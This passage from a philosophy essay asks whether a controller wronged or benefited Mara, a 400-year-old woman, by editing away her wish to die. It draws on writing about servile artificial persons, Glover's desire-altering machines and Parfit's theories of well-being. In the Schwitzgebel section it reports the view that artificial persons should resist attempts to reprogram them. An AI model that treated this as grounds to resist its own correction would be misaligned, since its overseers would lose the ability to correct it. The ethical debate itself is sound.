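Petersen also argues that even if a life of laundry turns out to be less fulfilling than, say, a sculptor's, the laundry lover hasn't been harmed. The laundry lover didn't exist before someone pressed the button, and would never have existed if that person had pressed the sculptor's button instead. This is an instance of the nonidentity problem, the difficulty of explaining how an act can wrong someone who owes their existence to it. The controller can't use this argument either, because Mara had already existed for 400 years. If the edit was bad, it was bad for her.

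Bartek Chomanski objects that whoever creates servile beings displays the vice of manipulativeness, as Schwitzgebel (2025) summarises it in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. The objection can apply even if no one suffers, because a person can be manipulative without leaving anyone worse off. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* argues that the objection covers a much wider range of artificial persons than people had noticed, and looks for cases it does not cover. On this view, the judgment of Mara's edit depends largely on why the controller made it. If the controller edited her because she might have won the argument, the controller was manipulative, however well she has done since.

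Schwitzgebel thinks the fault is also visible in the servant. His example is Klara, the artificial companion who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She would gladly die to make life a little better for the girl she serves. She is happy, and nobody is unhappy because of her. Schwitzgebel nevertheless calls creating such a being an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence to value herself as an equal but not the emotional capacity to do so. He argues that if you owe respect to every passenger you can see in a mirror, it would be odd to withdraw it from one of them on realising that the passenger is you. He doesn't expect to convince classical utilitarians, since a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure.

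Schwitzgebel doesn't object to humble work. He describes a man named Cam, who has cleaned up after students in the cafeteria of his university since graduating in the 1980s. Cam has never sought promotion, and he spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. Unlike Klara, someone like Cam would leave if the job became bad, and wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. Schwitzgebel thinks a person should be ready to reject the values that other people try to instil, and to rebel if they treat her badly enough. He thinks artificial persons should be inclined to resist attempts to reprogram them, and should have something like a long childhood to try out values before committing to a life of service. Mara had four centuries to try out values, but the controller discarded her conclusion while she was asleep and couldn't resist.

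### Bales's argument

Bales tests his argument on the hardest case he can, servants who are roughly as intelligent as humans and have no desires unrelated to serving. They find joy in their work, which never requires them to do anything immoral. They could leave at any time, and they have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, and that this is a strong reason not to create them, though other considerations could outweigh it.

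The first of Bales's two assumptions is that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others. It would be hard to explain how slavery or a controlling marriage damages someone's autonomy without mentioning the slaveholder or the husband. He quotes Joseph Raz, who thought that coercion and manipulation violate a person's independence by subjecting her will to someone else's.

The other assumption is that autonomy depends on a person's history, which Bales supports with an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and is thriving in her own way, but the dean can't stand her lack of application and has her hypnotised into a psychological twin of Ann, with the same values and appetite for work. Most people would say that Ann governs herself, and that the dean has badly damaged Beth's ability to do so. Since their present states of mind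 match, the difference must lie in how each of them came to be that way.

Bales grants that both assumptions are controversial. Strict coherentists, who think it doesn't matter where a person's outlook came from, would say Beth governs herself as well as Ann does.

Given these assumptions, Bales finds two faults in willing service. The first is that the servant's desires are derivative. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room and drives because a human wants to be elsewhere, and someone who always checks what another person wants before wanting anything hardly governs herself. Hill's wife is a milder case, since even she must have some wishes of her own. The second fault is that the servant's makers gave it these desires because the desires were useful to them, which Bales thinks impairs its autonomy whatever the desires are. A robot that loves folding sheets for its own sake, regardless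 of what anyone else wants, has only the second fault.

He then connects these judgments with two conditions that philosophers have placed on autonomy, the first of which is self-respect. A servant may believe that it has value, but if its reasons for acting always come from someone else's wishes, it isn't responding to that value, particularly when the master's life doesn't center on the servant.

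The second is procedural independence, meaning that a person's mind must have developed without too much illegitimate influence from outside. We all owe our desires to outside causes, so Bales needs to say which ones are illegitimate. Mele's answer is compulsion, which means bypassing an existing person's capacities for controlling her own mental life and leaving her with a desire that she can't in practice shed. A designer can do something similar when creating a person, by building in desires too deep to shed. Bales prefers to say that an influence is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for the person's agency. He thinks that someone who creates a person to satisfy their own whims shows this disrespect, while ordinary parents needn't and the laws of physics can't.

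One might object that people have bred labradors to enjoy fetching, and nobody thinks they wronged the dogs. Bales replies that labradors have plenty of other desires and often want to go on fetching after the human has had enough. Another objection is that a happy servant loses nothing by existing. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. He takes an example from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Their act would be wrong even if the child preferred that life to no life.

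The criticism of derivative desires hardly applies to Mara, because she has four centuries' worth of desires that didn't come from the controller, and wanting to live isn't wanting what someone else wants. But she does fail the condition of procedural independence, because the controller bypassed her control over her own mind as completely as hypnosis bypassed Beth's. By Mele's standard, the controller also compelled her if she can't get rid of the new wish, and a controller that wanted the edit to last would have made sure she couldn't.

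### Creating a desire and overwriting one

In a footnote, Bales sets aside brainwashing that overwrites earlier desires, saying it raises separate issues. Those are the issues in Mara's case. Petersen likewise limits his defence to servants designed from scratch, and says it is "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires that she would have rejected.

This concession is narrower than a critic of the controller might hope, because Mara's new wish isn't servile and the base case leaves open whether she would have rejected the change. Petersen also condemns engineering a person into a less fulfilling life than she would otherwise have had, but the controller will reply that it gave Mara a more fulfilling one.

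Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, gives a reason for distinguishing the two cases that doesn't depend on servility. He thinks parents could choose genes that incline a child towards certain desires without violating the child's autonomy, because that would require overriding the child's desires or decisions, and the child doesn't have any yet. Once a person has views about how her life should go, others can override them.

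So overwriting a desire can involve a wrong that creating one can't. The user of a Person-o-Matic also has an excuse for not asking the future laundry lover what it would like to want, because it doesn't exist yet. The controller had no such excuse and could have asked Mara on any evening in twenty years.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a case that falls between the two. A company builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, and spends the equivalent of millions of years training her. When she starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, the engineers delete the belief. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful brainwashing. They don't think the company can excuse it by pointing to Petersen's servants, because Emma didn't start out willing. The company couldn't obtain her consent either, because the process that needs her consent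 also produces it. Bostrom and Shulman worried about this kind of engineered consent. Emma at least had hardly any values to lose at the start, since she began as an incoherent blend of thousands of people's brain scans, whereas Mara had held her wish for twenty years.

Mara is better off than Bales's servants in another respect. They want only to serve, so no part of them could ever object to it. Bales allows that humans can't shed some desires, such as those for food and warmth, yet remain autonomous because these desires are a small part of a rich mental life. A wish to live that she can't shed might put Mara in much the same position as everyone else, since most people couldn't talk themselves out of wanting to live.

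Mara's case is therefore worse than the servant's in one way and better in another. The controller did her a more definite wrong than a designer does to a servant, because it overrode her. But it left her far more independent than the servant will ever be. The edited Mara may be quite autonomous, so people who ask only about her autonomy will miss most of what the controller did wrong.

### Glover's benevolent controllers

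Glover imagines a government in the distant future that can alter desires by stimulating the brain remotely. Unlike employers and slaveholders, who want something from the people they control, this government wants only to make people happier. It would be tempted to begin with the desires behind violent crime and racial prejudice, and would then notice how many other problems it could solve the same way.

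Glover's initial objections are practical. The government may be wrong about what will make people happy, and it may not stay benevolent. If people later wanted to take back control, it could switch off that desire too. Glover also thinks we would be right to dislike the inequality of power, even if the government never made us do anything we wouldn't have done anyway. All of this applies to Mara's controller. Having found that editing one unhappy woman is quicker than arguing with her, it is likely to be tempted to edit other people too.

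Glover then imagines a system that avoids these objections. The members of a community unanimously agree to let a machine alter their desires, and they program it themselves. Someone who wants to be a painter but would do much better as an engineer comes to want to be an engineer. Love is always mutual, and bored accountants come to find accountancy as absorbing as other people find stamp collecting. Nobody is at anyone else's mercy, and the machine makes no mistakes.

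He still finds it repugnant. Such a machine would probably be set to weaken the disruptive desires that new ways of living and thinking may depend on, so the community might never outgrow its present outlook. Its members would also give up what he calls self-creation, the lifelong and only partly successful project of shaping what sort of person one becomes. Someone who decides to move to Canada will also change, but through their own responses to living there.

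This describes Mara's loss better than slavery does. She had spent twenty years coming to a view about her life, and what she wanted next would have depended at least partly on her. The controller took that over, perhaps with great kindness, and it may never ask her for anything.

A determined utopian could answer Glover by designing people who don't care about self-creation. Glover replies that the same move would answer any objection to anything, and would make slavery acceptable so long as someone designed people who like being slaves. He gives the example of a contented Sisyphus, who wants only to roll stones. Suppose a controller wants to turn you into him. You protest that your strongest desire is to go on shaping your own life, and it replies that your future desire to roll stones will be stronger still. If the strength of desires is all that matters, you have no answer. The moment-by-moment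 total that favoured editing Mara relies on the same reasoning. Glover concludes that the value of directing one's own life can't consist in the contentment it brings.

He doesn't rule out all control of other people's desires. If someone could switch off an attacker's aggression, protecting the victims might justify it. But Mara wasn't a danger to anybody.

The controller could make more of Glover's distinction between two ways of valuing autonomy. Some people treat autonomy as a limit on what anyone may do to a person. Others want people to have as much of it as possible, and may accept an interference now that leaves the person freer later, such as stopping someone from selling himself into slavery. Death ends a person's choices even more completely than slavery does, so the controller could say that its one night of interference gave Mara centuries in which to make choices.

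Glover's examples of choices that restrict one's later freedom include becoming a nun, so the same argument could also justify a controller in removing novices' desire to become nuns. It also assumes that the centuries of choices will be Mara's own, which is doubtful if Enoch is right that injustice can make a desire less than fully one's own. Keeping her alive with her mind unchanged would have preserved most of those choices too. The edit has an advantage over this only if Mara chooses more freely without the wish than with it. That might be true if the wish was crowding everything else out of her life, but the controller would have to show that it was.

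Glover is less worried about people altering their own desires. He thinks a switch they controlled themselves could help them keep to a stable outlook by turning off passing desires that get in the way. But Mara's stable outlook for twenty years has been that she wants to die, so she might go against the controller's wishes and use the switch to turn off whatever pleasure in being alive still distracts her.

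### Where the comparison with slavery fails

Unlike a slave's contentment, which is useful to the master, Mara's may be useful only to her. This could matter a good deal to Bales, who objects to desires that a being has because they suit its maker. He suspects, in a footnote, that a designer could choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy, provided the designer had the being's flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue that flourishing. A selfless controller might hope to meet these conditions.

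But Bales also gives an example of someone who means well but still acts wrongly. While a woman is away from the table at a restaurant, her husband changes her order to a salad because it is healthier. She may be no worse off, but he had no right to do it. The controller went further, rather as if the husband had also altered her tastes so that she would be delighted with the salad.

Pruss (2026) argues in *We should not make human-like AI* that even well-meaning makers have no right to impose a purpose on a person's life, including the purpose of living freely. He is writing about artificial persons, and the principle seems too strong to apply generally, since parents who have a child hoping she will live freely don't seem to wrong her. It is more plausible when someone replaces a purpose the person already has.

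Mara's contentment probably serves the controller as well as her. It lets the controller keep its rule without using force, and it means she will never complain. A slaveholder would value the same things, even if the controller, unlike a slaveholder, has no work for her to do.

The comparison also fails in a way that favours the controller. People accept the argument about the contented slave because they already believe that slavery is wrong. The slave's owner can sell her, work her and punish her, and she has no standing to object, however content she is. There is no similar agreement that living is bad. Pruss doubts that a thousand years of our present kind of life would appeal to many of us, and even calls lives that long monstrous, but most people think that being alive is ordinarily necessary for anything else to go well. The argument therefore shows only that the edited Mara's contentment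 doesn't prove she is in a good condition, not that she is in a bad one.

The counterpart to slavery in Mara's case is that she can't refuse to go on living. She can refuse the controller's advice, its company and its idea of a good century, but it wouldn't allow her to die and has made sure that the idea won't occur to her. Her position is like that of citizens in a pleasant country that forbids them to emigrate and, when some of them complain, removes their wish to go. The closed border is wrong however nice the country is, and would be wrong even if nobody ever tried to cross it. Bales's servants have more freedom than Mara in this one respect, because they could walk out at any moment and merely lack the desire to.

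The comparison is much weaker for anyone who denies that a healthy person is entitled to end her life, since they will think the border ought to be closed. But most of them would still oppose letting a government edit the desires of people who want to cross it.

### The animal that wants to be eaten

In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large, friendly animal comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body for dinner. It wants to be eaten and is intelligent enough to say so. Zaphod orders four rare steaks. Arthur, who comes from Earth, is horrified and asks for a green salad. Zaphod thinks this must be better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

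Hardly anyone thinks the animal's enthusiasm settles the question. Petersen's argument seems to imply that the restaurant case is permissible, but even he says in a note that it probably isn't. Schwitzgebel says the animal fails to see that its life is worth more than a rich customer's brief dining experience. He compares it to a being with a mind like ours, created only to test the temperature of a can of soda and destroy itself in the process.

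The animal's case is the reverse of Mara's. Its designers gave it a wish to die and the restaurant wants to kill it, while the controller gave Mara a wish to live and wants to keep her alive. If the animal's wish doesn't give the restaurant permission to kill it, because the restaurant is relying on a wish that someone implanted to suit the restaurant, then Mara's wish doesn't give the controller permission to keep her alive either.

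A defender of the controller can answer that killing someone requires permission but letting them live doesn't. If we disregard both the animal's consent and Mara's, the ordinary rule against killing applies to both, so Arthur is right to order the salad and nobody may kill Mara. The controller also doesn't have to do anything to keep her alive, because she is healthy and no longer wants to die.

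This answer is correct, but it doesn't justify the edit, just as our duty not to kill Rawls's converts wouldn't justify converting them. Before the edit, the controller could have kept Mara alive only by force, and would have had to justify that force for as long as she wanted to die. Her new wish removes the need for that justification but doesn't provide it.

The animal's case also shows why the wrong lies in producing the wish rather than in how others treat the person afterwards. Petersen thinks that if the laundry ran out, we would owe the laundry lovers some needlessly dirty clothes. By the same reasoning, Arthur is unkind to order a salad, since the animal wants to be eaten. Neither eating it nor disappointing it seems right, and not breeding such an animal would have avoided the choice. Mara's friends are in an easier position, because they can enjoy her company without approving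 of the edit.

An implanted wish to live may still deserve more weight than an implanted wish to die. Suppose that at 450 Mara needs an operation and agrees to it because she wants to live. A surgeon who had nothing to do with the edit should surely operate. But a stranger who had nothing to do with breeding the animal should surely refuse if it asked to be killed. One reason is that if operating is a mistake, Mara will still be alive to reconsider, while killing the animal can't be undone. The controller can't rely on this reason, because it has prevented Mara from reconsidering and from acting on any new conclusion.

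If the restaurant had bought an intelligent animal that wanted to live, and had changed its desires a week before serving it so that it wanted to be eaten, that would seem clearly worse than breeding a willing one. The controller also changed Mara's desires, but from wanting to die to wanting to live. Many people will judge this far less harshly because they think that living is good for Mara and dying was bad for the animal. They may be right, but that is a claim about what her life is worth to her, and they could make it just as well if she still wanted to die.

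## Whether the edited person is better off

Even if the controller had no right to edit Mara, the edit could have been good for her. Whether it was depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes three kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils her desires. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people and others, such as being deceived, are bad for them, regardless of what they want.

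### Three futures

Mara could die tonight, live on still wishing to die, or live on with that wish edited away. Her first 400 years are the same in all three futures, so only what comes next can make one future better for her than another. This example covers the next hundred years and uses invented numbers. Death scores zero on every theory, and each year of life scores above or below zero.

Suppose that a year Mara lives unwillingly contains slightly more unhappiness than happiness (−2), while an edited year is cheerful (+5). The edit leaves some of her desires alone, such as wanting to see her friends, and living satisfies those in either future (+4). While she has the wish to die, each year of life frustrates it (−10). The wish to live that replaces it is just as strong, and each year satisfies it (+10). On an objective list, she gets less out of knowledge and friendship when she is weary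 (+3) than when she is interested in them (+6). Parfit's examples of things that are bad for people include being deprived of liberty and being manipulated. Mara loses 1 a year for the first, because the controller won't let her die, and 50 for the second, on the night of the edit.

| Theory | Dies now | Lives on unwillingly | Lives on edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0 | −2 a year: −200 | +5 a year: +500 |
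| Desire satisfaction | 0 | 4 − 10 = −6 a year: −600 | 4 + 10 = +14 a year: +1,400 |
| Objective list | 0 | 3 − 1 = +2 a year: +200 | 6 − 1 = +5 a year, less 50: +450 |

On all three theories, Mara is best off if her desires are edited. If she stays alive and still wants to die, she is better off than dead only on the objective list theory.

The theories of well-being diverge much more over a cruder edit. Liking and wanting seem to depend on different systems in the brain, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* points out, so a controller might make Mara want to live without making her enjoy it. A hedonist would then score the edited future at −200, the same as the unwilling one, and say the edit hadn't benefited her. She would score +150 on the objective list, 50 less than if the controller had left her alone, and still +1,400 on the desire theory. So we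 can't say whether the edit benefits her without knowing what it changed besides her wish to die.

On the theory that Parfit calls preference-hedonism, one state of mind is better for a person than another if he prefers it, even if it is less cheerful. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, and on this theory he was right to refuse. The old Mara might likewise have preferred her weariness, thinking it a clearer state of mind than the good cheer the controller would give her. The edited Mara prefers the good cheer. A preference-hedonist therefore has to decide which of Mara's preferences to count, just as a desire theorist does.

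The theory that most helps the controller is a possible compromise that Parfit mentions at the end. Perhaps knowledge, love and beauty have little value for someone who doesn't want them, and wanting something worthless has little value either. What is good for people would then be to have good things and strongly want them. Suppose the old Mara had friends and plenty to learn but no longer cared about either. On this view, she lacked only the desire for them, and the edit supplied it.

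### Satisfying, frustrating and extinguishing a desire

A desire is satisfied when what the person wants comes about, and frustrated when it doesn't and she goes on wanting it. The edit removes Mara's wish to die without satisfying or frustrating it. She is still alive, but she no longer minds.

The table assumed that a person loses nothing when a desire is removed. This assumption is part of what Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, calls a concurrentist theory, on which people benefit from getting what they want while they still want it. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* lists the timing of the benefit, and whether a person must know that she got what she wanted, among the most important choices for desire theorists.

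An example from Parfit makes concurrentism hard to accept. An exile wants very much to be a good parent, but his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, and he never finds out. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about his own life, this makes the exile's life worse. Parfit sees no good reason to change that verdict if the children's troubles begin only after the exile dies. His death ends his desire to be a good parent, so if that desire still counts, the one the controller deleted may count too.

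We can't count every lost desire as a harm. A woman who wanted to be an astronaut at five and is now a contented dentist hasn't failed. *The Desire Machine* points out that if we judged each change by the desires a person had before it, we would have to say that people should never have given up what they wanted as children.

These cases may differ in whether the person wanted the thing only on condition that she went on wanting it. If you want a swim this afternoon but no longer feel like one by three o'clock, you lose nothing by not swimming. The exile, however, wanted his children to flourish whether or not he went on caring about it. Mara's wish could be of either kind, and the controller could have found out which by asking her whether she would still want to be dead if she came to love living again. If she said "of course not", she would lose nothing by having the wish removed. But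 she might say that her life had reached its proper end and that loving a few more centuries of it would only spoil its shape.

A desire theorist therefore has to decide how much weight to give the former wish to die and the new wish to live. Let v be the weight of the former wish, from 0 if it no longer counts to 1 if it counts in full, and let w be the weight of the new one. Each year after the edit then scores 4 − 10v + 10w.

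| Which desires count | v | w | Each edited year | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those she has at the time | 0 | 1 | +14 | +1,400 |
| Both the lost wish and the new one | 1 | 1 | +4 | +400 |
| Neither the lost wish nor the new one | 0 | 0 | +4 | +400 |
| The lost wish but not the new one | 1 | 0 | −6 | −600 |

With the last pair of weights, Mara would have been better off dying, and the edit was no better for her than being kept alive by force. If she would also have hated being changed, the edit was worse for her than force. With any other pair in the table, the edit was better for her than death. So a desire theorist who thinks the edit was bad for Mara must count the lost wish and find a reason to discount the new one.

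### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit offers such a reason. He imagines telling you that he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it will become very painful if you go without for an hour, and he will make sure that you never run out. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either. Your days will otherwise go on as before.

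Parfit imagines that I make you addicted to a drug. You would mildly regret being an addict, since carrying a supply around is a small nuisance, but each morning you would have a far stronger desire for the drug, which you would promptly satisfy. If a life goes better the more desire-fulfilment it contains, then thousands of these satisfied desires outweigh one mild regret, and I have benefited you. Parfit finds this implausible and thinks it is in no way better for you to have these desires and fulfil them.

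The controller may have done something very similar to Mara, with another day of life in place of the injection. She wakes every morning with a strong desire to see the next day, and she always gets it. The +10 a year in the table comes entirely from satisfying this desire. If the desire brought no pleasure, as in the cruder edit, she would hardly differ from Parfit's addict. In the base case she is also glad, and a hedonist can count that in her favour, but the desire theorist's figure doesn't depend on it.

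Parfit rejects the proposal to exclude desires that a person would prefer not to have, because it would also exclude the desire to be out of pain. Someone in agony would prefer not to have that desire, since without it the agony wouldn't trouble her, yet the agony is bad for her. The exclusion wouldn't help in Mara's case anyway, because she is happy to have her new wish.

Parfit's solution is to stop adding up desires and consider only a person's global preferences, which are about some part of her life considered as a whole, or about all of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you have already taken the morning desires into account in forming that preference, so we needn't count them again. In support, Parfit also imagines a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, the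 endless life eventually has the higher total, however good the fifty years are. Parfit doesn't believe it would be the better life, and he thinks he would probably globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he got.

Mara is 400 and thinks her life is finished. If having a finished life were worth 50,000 points to her, the edited future, at 14 points a year, would be worth more after about 3,570 years. However many points she gave a finished life, a long enough edited future would score higher with a controller that added up her desires.

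But global preferences settle the addict's case because he prefers the same thing before and after. Mara prefers a life that ends now before the edit and one that continues after it. Parfit considers a minor conflict of this kind, in which you can go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and would be glad of either choice. He suggests comparing how glad you would be, so if you would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of the play, the play gives you the better evening. That seems sensible for an evening, but the controller can decide how glad Mara will be, and can make her new preference for life stronger than her old preference for death.

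One could avoid this by judging what is good for her by her earlier preference. Henry Sidgwick considered a view on which a person's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw, and vividly imagined, the consequences of everything he could do. Mara was well informed and wanted to die, so on this view dying was best for her. But she may not have been able to imagine vividly what it would be like to love living again after twenty years without it. Parfit notes that Sidgwick rejected the view because a fully informed person might still desire something irrational.

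### Arneson's pill

In 2006, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that edits a person's whole outlook rather than a single wish. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill will instantly and painlessly remove his desires for these things and give him a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It will also raise his lifetime satisfaction, so he should take it if satisfaction measures how well his life goes.

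Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. One explanation is that the friend's life with the pill and his life without it are too different to compare, because each goes well by standards that the other lacks. But then we also have no reason, for his sake, to knock the pill out of his hand.

Rawls had already objected to the idea of a person who would find it easy to take the pill. In a 1982 essay, he said that measuring everyone's satisfaction on a single public scale turns people into "bare persons", who are ready to take up any new convictions and give up any loyalties for the promise of greater overall satisfaction. Someone who would trade Sam for television to be more satisfied overall doesn't seem to love Sam very much now.

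The controller treats Mara as a bare person in this sense, since it assumes that she can become better off by exchanging a conviction for a more rewarding one. But Arneson's pill destroys his attachments, whereas the edit preserves Mara's friendships, which dying would have ended, and may well bring her closer to her friends. This difference favours the controller. If she cared about those friendships more than about the completeness of her life, Rawls's point about loyalty would count in favour of the edit.

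### St. Jules's argument

The writer Michael St. Jules thinks that taking Arneson's pill would be worse for anyone who preferred not to take it. He tests this view on a harder example, in which the new life consists of happily reading about science, which few people would call degrading. The man in this example is already happy and fulfilled, and would be more so afterwards. St. Jules still thinks the new satisfaction can't make up for the loss to the attitudes the man already has. By attitudes he means all the ways things can seem good or bad to someone, including desires, attachments, pleasures and moral intuitions.

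St. Jules's argument relies on an asymmetry between forcing the pill on the man and leaving him alone. If we force it on him, he objects at the time, although he will approve later. If we leave him alone, we treat him as he wants throughout, and nobody has a complaint, because he never acquires the attitudes that would have made him grateful for the pill. For St. Jules, respecting people means listening to the attitudes they have, and creating new ones that agree with us amounts to imposing our own.

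He concludes in favour of a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have but neutral to create new preferences and satisfy them. The view follows a slogan from population ethics, that we should be in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The political philosopher Brian Barry adapted the slogan to desires. The bottom row of the second table shows this view, with the old wish counting and the new one not.

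One reply St. Jules considers is that people are often wrong about what is good for them. He agrees, but thinks people who make this mistake have usually neglected something they care about or will come to care about anyway, as a smoker neglects his health in old age. Arneson doesn't neglect anything of that kind by refusing the pill, since the desires it would satisfy will exist only if he takes it.

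Another reply is that the pill would be better for the man, but we have a duty not to force it on him. St. Jules finds it odd that a duty owed to the man should protect him from what is best for him. He adds that if the duty is only a rule about what we may do, it gives us no reason to stop somebody else from forcing the pill on him. Utilitarians can say that respecting consent has better results in the long run because it maintains trust and we are often mistaken about what will benefit people. St. Jules accepts these as good practical reasons to leave the man alone even if the pill would benefit him, but he denies that it would.

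A harder objection concerns which attitudes we should count. If we count only those the man has now, we ignore changes that are certain to come naturally. If we count those he will have as long as we do nothing, we get a strange result when he is about to swallow the pill, thinking it is a sweet. If we do nothing, he will soon be delighted with his new life, so apparently we shouldn't warn him. We can avoid both results by counting only the attitudes that will exist whatever we choose, but St. Jules thinks this leaves out too much, because an attitude that exists only as a result of our choice can still matter in other ways once it exists. Dietz (2023) calls views of this type reactive and argues that several general formulations of them all have significant drawbacks.

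A compromise view gives new attitudes some weight, but less than old ones. In Mara's case, if the lost wish counts in full and her new wish has a fraction w of the weight of an old one, an edited year scores 10w − 6. The edit is then better for her than death only if w is more than 0.6. St. Jules rejects the compromise because a large enough gain could still override what a person cares about.

### Changing the desire to fit the world

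Heathwood thinks that, as far as a person's own interests go, changing her desires to fit the world is just as good as changing the world to fit her desires. He argues against Dale Dorsey, who gives the example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that makes her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. She would be equally satisfied either way. Dorsey thinks that she owes it to herself to become an astronaut, and that the pill's effect gives her no reason to take it, because a consideration can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only after she has acted.

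Heathwood suspects we side with Dorsey for reasons that have nothing to do with changing desires. We dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. He first replaces the pill with a little more thought, then removes the other two features in a new example. A man called Riesen is choosing between white and gray for his house. Riesen prefers white now but would come to prefer gray if he thought a little longer, and he would be permanently happy with either. By Dorsey's reasoning, Riesen should pick white before his preference changes. Heathwood thinks it obviously doesn't matter what Riesen does.

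Heathwood is right about Riesen, but Mara's case has two of the features he removed. She has wanted to die for twenty years, and something that acts on her brain would change her mind for her. Heathwood treats these features as distortions, but a critic of the controller might say they are why the edit was bad for Mara. Riesen doesn't care how he arrives at a colour, so his case tells us little about someone who cares a great deal about how she arrives at her view of her life.

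*The Desire Machine* takes Heathwood's equivalence to its extreme by imagining minor neurosurgery that makes you want everything that actually happens. Nothing disappoints you any more, so you have no reason to change anything, and you become lethargic. If satisfied desires are what make people well off, you couldn't be better off, which seems absurd. The paper's solution is that desires can fit their objects or fail to, just as fear fits only what is dangerous. A desire fits when its object is desirable, and satisfying it does you more good the better it fits, so contentment with the world's injustices does you little good.

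On this theory, Mara's edit may have benefited her. Unlike the desire machine, which makes people want whatever happens, the controller gave her a single new desire, for something most people think is worth wanting. According to the paper, what is fitting to desire can vary between individuals, as dog food is desirable for a dog, so living on might be worth wanting for most people but not for Mara at 400. If her life is still worth wanting, though, her new desire to live is fitting, unlike her old desire to die, and the edit left her better off. A desire theorist who adopts this theory has to ask what her life is worth, as objective-list theorists do from the start.

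### The depressed patient

A preference-affecting view, which counts the wish a person loses but not the new desires she gains, seems to forbid too much. Successfully treating a depressed patient who wants to die also replaces that wish with new desires, so the view seems to imply that doctors should not treat her.

For most patients the view doesn't have this result, because they don't only want to die. Suppose a woman wants to die only because she is suffering, and still wants to see her daughter grow up. Her wish to die is instrumental, so it adds no weight to her desire for the suffering to stop. If a year of suffering counts as −8 for her and a year with her daughter as +6, she scores −2 a year untreated, which is worse than death. Once treatment has stopped the suffering, she scores +6, all of it from a desire she already had. St. Jules allows for this kind of case, suggesting that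 a pill could be better for someone if, without it, she would suffer a lot more or come to wish she had taken it.

By the same reasoning, if Mara wants to die because she is bored, a controller who cures the boredom gives her something she already wanted, but one who deletes the wish and leaves the boredom gives her nothing she wanted. On this view, the loss of the wish counts fully against the edit only if she wanted to die for its own sake, because she judged her life complete.

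Heathwood describes a harder case. Steven has major depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. Drug C also makes people prefer cold weather, and Drug W makes them prefer warm weather. Steven is too depressed to care what the weather is like now or later, but he lives in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold, and he will stay there. Clearly he should take Drug C. But we can't explain why if we ignore every preference that a treatment creates, because he will like the cold only if he takes Drug C.

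A preference-affecting theorist can answer that creating a desire in Steven harms him if it goes unsatisfied but does him no good if it is satisfied. Drug W is therefore the worse drug, because it would leave him longing for sunshine in Fargo. This answer makes the view stricter about the edit, because any desire the controller gives Mara and fails to satisfy counts against the edit, and satisfying her other new desires doesn't count in its favor.

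It doesn't help with a patient who has even less left than Steven. Suppose depression has left her with a numbness she doesn't mind and only one desire, to be dead for its own sake. Treatment would restore her love of music and her interest in other people. If these count as new desires, the view still implies that recovery would be no better for her, which is very hard to believe.

St. Jules can reply that these desires aren't new. He is inclined to count dispositions as attitudes, so a child who would enjoy the piano if she tried it already has an attitude that lessons could satisfy. Perhaps the numb patient is still disposed to love music, and her illness hides this. But severe depression can damage the capacity for enjoyment, and then it is unclear whether treatment reveals an old disposition or creates a new one. One could also count the desires she had before she fell ill, since Dorsey,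 according to Heathwood, gives past desires as much weight as present ones. That would support treating her, but it would also support editing Mara, who presumably spent most of 380 years wanting to live, and the dentist's childhood ambition to be an astronaut would also count.

### Before and after

There may be two answers to whether the edit was good for Mara, though each way of scoring it so far has looked for one. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another, because some experiences transform what people care about. On her view, even a worrying adaptive preference can be good, in an important sense, for the person who ends up with it.

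The edit transforms what Mara cares about, though it isn't adaptation in the strict sense. On the evening before the edit, she does not yet wish to live, and by everything she values then, acquiring that wish would be bad. A year later the wish is part of how she lives, and losing it would be bad for her. Both judgments can be true, just as moving abroad can be a loss to a woman who loves her village and good for the person she becomes.

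If Mara's standpoints on the evening before the edit and a year later have equal authority, there may be no answer to whether the edit was good for her overall. The controller can't assume there is one and claim to have acted for her benefit. The controller decided on the evening before, when Mara's later standpoint, from which the edit looked good, didn't exist and would exist only if the controller went ahead. Dorsey would say that it couldn't yet count as a reason. A doctor who treats Mara a year later is in a different position, because she already wishes to live.

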